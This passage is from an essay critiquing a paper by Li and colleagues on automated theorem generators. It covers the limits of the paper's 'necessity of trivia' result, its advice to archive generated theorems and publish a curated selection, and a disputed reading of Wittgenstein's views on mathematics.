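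In their subtitle, Li and colleagues call this "the provable necessity of trivia", which is a little too strong. The exact figures hold for one specially constructed family of cases, but in another, a generator can learn to produce all the valuable statements and nothing else. The opponent also chooses the worst possible order for the program, while mathematicians don't time their publications to make a program fail. Since the theorem is about an endless run, we can't use it to judge whether 100,000 shallow theorems a day are too many. In the model, each statement is also either valuable or not, and this never changes, while a real theorem may go unused for a century before somebody needs it.

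They advise keeping everything in an archive and publishing a selection from it. The selection has to draw on examples of what mathematicians value, because the checker cannot supply them. Like a formula that predicts medical costs perfectly, the checker is reliable on a question other than the one we most want answered.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues compare one input of their model, the checker, to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which treats all equations alike as pseudo-propositions. They compare the other input, the literature, to his later view that the meaning of a mathematical sentence lies in its use, which we can only observe as it unfolds. In their paraphrase, a practice can outgrow its own record only if its members keep asserting sentences that, "by its current lights, say nothing".

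The paraphrase conflates two ideas. In the *Tractatus*, an equation says nothing because it could not have been false, whether it is a great theorem or 1 + 1 = 2. The model's trivial statements are merely dull. Its valuable statements can also be put into language, since each can be written out in full and anyone can add that it is worth knowing. In the cases the theorem covers, silence would be the wrong policy, because a generator that eventually stops making statements of doubtful worth may miss almost everything that the literature has left out.
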